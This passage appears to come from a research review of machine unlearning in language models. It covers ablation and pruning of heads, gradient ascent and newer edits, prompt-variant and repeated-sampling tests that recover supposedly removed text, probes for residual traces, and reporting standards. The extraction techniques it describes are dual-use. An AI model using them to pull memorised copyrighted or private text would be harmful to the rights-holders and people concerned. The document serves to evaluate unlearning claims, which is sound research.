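| Pruning hundreds of heads | Longer prefixes before the same suffix | The remaining heads can still reach the text |

Huang and colleagues ran such a test on the tuned GPT-Neo model and recovered some of the supposedly unlearned text. Eichin and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how their ablations affect robustness. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro warn that longer prompts or sampling might still recover text from their pruned models, and they describe pruning as a way to suppress recitation, not as unlearning.

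Their results are weak evidence that longer prompts would help. The pruned GPT-2 XL still recited 6% of the sequences tested with 16-token prefixes, 8.5% with 32-token prefixes and 23% with 50-token prefixes, even though the suffixes also grew longer. But the three tests used different sets of sequences, and the Pythia models showed no steady rise. Testing the same suffixes with increasingly long prefixes would show whether extra context compensates for the missing heads.

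If any prompt still produces the text after the ablation, the model must still store it. If no prompt does, the text may be gone, or the ablation may have damaged the model's ability to process prompts in general. Testing prompts for other memorised sequences helps to distinguish these explanations, because removing one passage should leave the others intact, whereas damaging prompt processing should affect many of them.

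Comparing the suffix's generation probability with a control model's would also show how much information specific to the passage remained.

### Why several triggers do not prove spread-out storage

Pythia reproduced the end of the Dursley sentence after several versions of its opening. This fits the distributed view well, because if different layers hold different fragments of a passage, and each fragment responds to different features of the prompt, many combinations of features should be enough to trigger recall.

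Several prompts could trigger the same sequence even if the model stored it in only one place. Different wordings could lead to much the same internal state by the middle layers, and one small set of weights could respond to that state. The number of prompts that work therefore shows how flexibly the model responds to cues, rather than how many places store the sequence.

Even if a memorised sequence depends on one trigger, it may not be stored in one place. Xu and colleagues' largest model recited an excerpt at length only when given its opening, but the rest of the excerpt could have been stored across every layer.

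Finding several triggers is therefore only weak evidence that storage is spread out. Suppose the chance of finding them is 90% if storage is spread out and 60% if it is local. A researcher who initially thought the two equally likely should then raise the probability of spread-out storage from 50% to 60%.

Ablation would be more informative if researchers tested it with several triggers for the same passage. If the passage is stored in one place, disabling that place should end recall from every trigger and leave other memorised passages intact. If the ablated part only detects a cue, some triggers may stop working while others still produce the full text. If storage is spread across many parts, disabling any one of them should lower the suffix's probability somewhat after every trigger, and disabling more should lower it further. The model may have backup parts, so researchers would have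 to disable parts both singly and in combination before concluding that the passage has no particular location.

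## Does blocking recall from one prompt remove the sequence?

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer produces a given text. The surest way is to delete the text from the training data and retrain from scratch, but this costs too much for a large model. Developers therefore adjust the trained model's weights, aiming for a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the text.

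Testing only the original prefix can mislead, because the unlearning method has usually trained the model on it. Greedy decoding can also make a small change look like a complete removal. Suppose a model gives every token of a 32-token suffix a probability of 0.99. Unlearning lowers the first token's probability to 0.4, raises another token's to 0.5 and changes nothing else. Greedy decoding now picks the other token, but a user who samples from the model would still see the whole suffix in about 29% of attempts (0.4 × 0.99³¹).

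### A thousand variants of each trigger

Huang and colleagues tested three unlearning methods on GPT-Neo 125M, using memorised passages made up of a 50-token trigger and a 50-token suffix. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training update to raise the loss on the passage. Sparse fine-tuning does the same but changes only 0.1% of the weights, as in Stoehr and colleagues' work on where recall is located. Neuron pruning switches off 0.1% of the model's MLP units.

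The experiment used about 1,000 variants of the trigger for each passage. Some variants cut tokens from the front of the trigger or extended it by up to 20 tokens into the suffix. Others replaced a word with a similar one suggested by ChatGPT. The table shows the average number of tokens that matched the memorised text. For the variants, it counts only the most successful prompt for each passage.

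| Method | Original trigger | Best position change | Best word change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

After gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the model recited 22% of the passages in full when given the original trigger, and 56% when given the trigger and its variants, counting a passage if any of these prompts produced it. About 44% of the passages that seemed to be gone therefore came back in full from another prompt. Neuron pruning blocked recall more reliably, but the pruned model often wrote repetitive text when given a variant, so some of the method's apparent success came from damage to the model's writing.

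One of the passages was a line of data from the cryptocurrency Ethereum, containing a long code of letters and digits. After gradient ascent, the model garbled the code when given the original trigger. When Huang and colleagues removed the first few characters of the trigger, it wrote out the code perfectly. (The code is a constant that occurs in most Ethereum blocks, so the model had probably seen it after many different prefixes.)

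A Shakespeare sonnet gives weaker evidence. The pruned model failed to continue it from the original trigger and succeeded from a longer one, but the longer trigger supplied more than half the words of the missing lines.

The columns of the table are not directly comparable, because the original score comes from one prompt and each variant score is the best of many. The best score is the right one for testing a claim that the text is gone, since a single success refutes it, but it is a poor measure of how far unlearning weakened recall. If 600 of the 1,000 variants worked before unlearning and five worked afterwards, the best score would be the same. Running all the variants on the model before unlearning would show the difference.

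Repeating the tests on similar passages that the model never saw would show how much of a match comes from prediction and luck. Luck can't explain many of the full recitations. Picking the best of 1,000 outputs makes a chance match at most 1,000 times more likely, and in unpredictable text a chance match of 50 tokens is far rarer than one in 1,000. Luck may explain some of the rise in the averages.

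A bigger concern is that the prompt can give away part of the answer. A trigger that includes the first 20 tokens of the suffix supplies 40% of the answer, so the model doesn't have to generate any of those tokens that unlearning had changed. The word changes are better evidence because they reveal none of the suffix, and they still raised the match by 12 tokens for gradient ascent and 11 for sparse fine-tuning.

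### Newer ways of suppressing recall

Merullo and colleagues repeated the position test on OLMo 2 7B after three newer edits. Moving the prompt raised the average match from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens for their own edit, which removes low-curvature directions from the weights. The match rose from 6.3 to 12.8 tokens for an edit that removes the weakest components of the weight matrices, and from 4.6 to 9.8 tokens for BalancedSubnet, which uses a list of memorised passages to learn which weights to switch off.

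They conclude that these edits are far less sensitive to the prompt's position than the older methods. This is true in absolute terms, since the match grew by five to seven tokens for the edits and by 16 for gradient ascent. In relative terms, however, it roughly doubled for all three edits, while it rose by 84% for gradient ascent and 57% for sparse fine-tuning. The newer edits leave less text to recover, but testing only the original trigger still misses about half of what a better-placed prompt would find.

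BalancedSubnet also depended heavily on its list. After the edit, the model recited 6% of a separate set of web passages from the same source as the list, but 60% of a set of historical quotations. After Merullo and colleagues' own edit, which uses no list, the model recited 3.4% of the web passages and 16.1% of the quotations.

Given a memorised prefix, the model edited with BalancedSubnet often wrote "measure measure measure". A model that had never seen the passage would normally write an ordinary continuation. The edited model therefore still responds differently to many memorised passages, even though it no longer recites them.

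### What would a model that never saw the text do?

Repeated sampling is another way to test a model after unlearning. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) applied it to questions about fictional authors, which test knowledge rather than verbatim recall. They trained a small Llama model on the questions and answers, then used various methods to make it unlearn some of them. The table shows how often the model gave the right answer at least once.

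| Model | One answer | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| After NPO, a common unlearning method | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| After BLUR-NPO, a variant of it | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| After RULE, the researchers' own method | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| Trained without these questions | 16.9% | 62.2% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget. The last row weakens this conclusion considerably. A model that had never seen the questions still found the right answer 62.2% of the time with 128 attempts, and NPO scored only about 12 percentage points higher. BLUR-NPO scored below that model, so its 55.2% is not evidence that any memorised content survived.

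One of their examples from another test shows how this happens. The question is which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, and the answer is 669. A model trained without the news article produced 669 in at least one of 64 attempts, presumably because numbers just above 666 are obvious guesses.

RULE's 4.1% is lower than a model with no knowledge of the answers should score by guessing. RULE may have taught the model to refuse such questions or write something irrelevant. Or it may have taught the model to avoid the correct answers, which would require some information about them. If the aim is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data, its score should match that of a model trained without the data, which may be well above zero.

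Models that Liu and colleagues retrained without certain sequences still completed about 40% of them verbatim. That share fell to about 1% when the researchers removed partial matches as well as exact copies. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with 1,000 sequences and a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and also reports that a significant share remained extractable.

A test prompt can also supply the information it is meant to detect in the model. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined prompts that a computer search had optimised to recover unlearned answers to a multiple-choice test. They estimate that such a prompt can carry about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the roughly 1,430 needed to encode the answers it recovered. The answers could therefore have come from the prompt rather than the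 weights. Choosing the best of 1,000 similarly worded prompts adds only about ten bits.

Tests that train an unlearned model further, to see whether the information returns, have a similar weakness. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5 on some of the questions about the invented authors, and its accuracy on the other questions improved. Phi-1.5 was released before these authors were invented, so it could not have been remembering the answers. Feng and colleagues recommend that tests put as little information into the model as possible.

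The Hubble models would allow a better-controlled test. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models, with both models in a pair having either one or eight billion parameters. Each pair had the same training data, except that one model's data also included inserted book passages, biographies and other texts. They chose at random how often each text appeared, from zero to 256 times. Researchers can make the model with the insertions unlearn a text and compare it with the model trained without them. The texts assigned zero copies also provide unseen passages of the same kind as the inserted ones.

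### Do traces remain inside the model?

Even if no prompt makes a model reproduce a passage, its internal states may still show that it memorised the passage. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, tested this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states. They took memorised texts, such as the MIT software licence, and wrote a paraphrase of each that the model had not memorised. They trained the probe on all but one pair to distinguish originals from paraphrases, then tested it on the remaining pair. A probe that succeeds must be using something that memorised texts have in common, since it was not trained on the pair used to test it.

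In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the probe's accuracy was 0.929 before unlearning. It was still 0.929 after three unlearning methods and 0.857 after a fourth. Rupa and Andy conclude that suppressing a model's output does not remove its encoding of the text.

These figures only weakly support that conclusion. With seven originals and seven paraphrases, 0.929 means 13 correct out of 14, and 0.857 means 12. When Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels, the 95th percentile of the best accuracy across several layers was also 0.929. The accuracy stayed the same even after gradient ascent practically destroyed the model, raising its perplexity on other text from 191 to 10,198.

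Some of the signal must come from differences in wording, because a Pythia model with random weights, which has memorised nothing, showed about three-fifths of the trained model's average effect. But its signal was strongest in the first layer and vanished by the last, whereas the trained model's peaked in the fourth of six layers. Rupa and Andy therefore base their claims on the deeper layers.

A test on a much smaller model is more convincing because it includes a control. Rupa and Andy trained this model to recall nine invented secrets, then trained it to imitate a model that had never seen them. Its probability of producing a secret fell from nearly 1 to about 3 in 100,000, with almost no loss of general performance. Yet the probe scored 0.922 on the retrained model and no more than 0.661 on the model it imitated, so two models can behave almost identically and still differ internally.

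But the probe detects only whether a text resembles memorised text, which requires no information about what comes next, so the trace it finds isn't a copy of the passage. When Rupa and Andy removed the direction that the probe reads at one layer of Pythia, the model kept reciting, and the typical probability of a correct token fell by at most 11%. Recall did not depend on the signal at that layer, so finding the signal after unlearning doesn't show that the model could still reproduce the text.

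A low probe score can also be mistaken for erasure. Rupa and Andy trained Pythia to suppress the signal, and the probe's accuracy in the last layer fell to zero. A probe that gets every label wrong can still distinguish the two classes, since swapping its labels would make every answer right. Accuracy near 50% would have indicated that the probe could find nothing.

### What should a removal claim report?

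Anyone claiming that a sequence is gone needs to list the prompts that failed to produce it. By Cooper and colleagues' definition, an extraction procedure must specify the set of prompts for each passage. The list should include prefixes from different parts of the passage and state how much of the suffix each one reveals. *Cascade* (2026) takes a similar approach to facts, averaging results over five kinds of question, including paraphrases and indirect questions, with 4,400 answers per model. A report should give the result for the most successful prompt as well as the average, since the average can mask a prompt that works every time and the top result alone doesn't show a large overall improvement. It should also give generation probabilities.

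Testers should also run the same prompts on a control model that never saw the passage. If there isn't one, they should test the original model on similar unseen text that is as repetitive as the passage. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) reports that two models gave high probabilities to parts of "Drive", a song by The Weeknd released after their training, because its lines repeat. It also found that different models can reproduce different parts of a work, so test passages chosen for one model may miss what another has memorised.

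The report should also identify the exact checkpoint. In *Train Once, Answer All*, the share of extractable sequences varied during ordinary training and was highest at the checkpoint used to select them. If sequences are chosen because one checkpoint recites them, the model will tend to recite fewer of them after any change to its weights. To separate this effect from unlearning, researchers could give another copy of the model the same amount of training on unrelated text. Further training can also bring a sequence back, as the work on latent memorisation suggests, and Rupa and Andy cite a study in which storing the weights at lower precision undid unlearning. The claim therefore covers only the version tested, which should be the one people will use.

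Finally, the report should show what else the edit changed, and measuring perplexity alone can miss most of the damage. Merullo and colleagues' edit raised OLMo 2 7B's perplexity on ordinary text only from 19.0 to 22.8, but it reduced the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 67.5% to 44.7%.

A claim that a model has unlearned knowledge as well as wording needs to be tested on related text. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, compared scores on the unlearned text with scores on new text that a model could generate using what it had learned from the original. The scores differed substantially in 61.1% of cases, and the related text usually appeared less thoroughly unlearned. For example, a model can pass a test for having unlearned a novel but show no notable change on fan fiction based on it.
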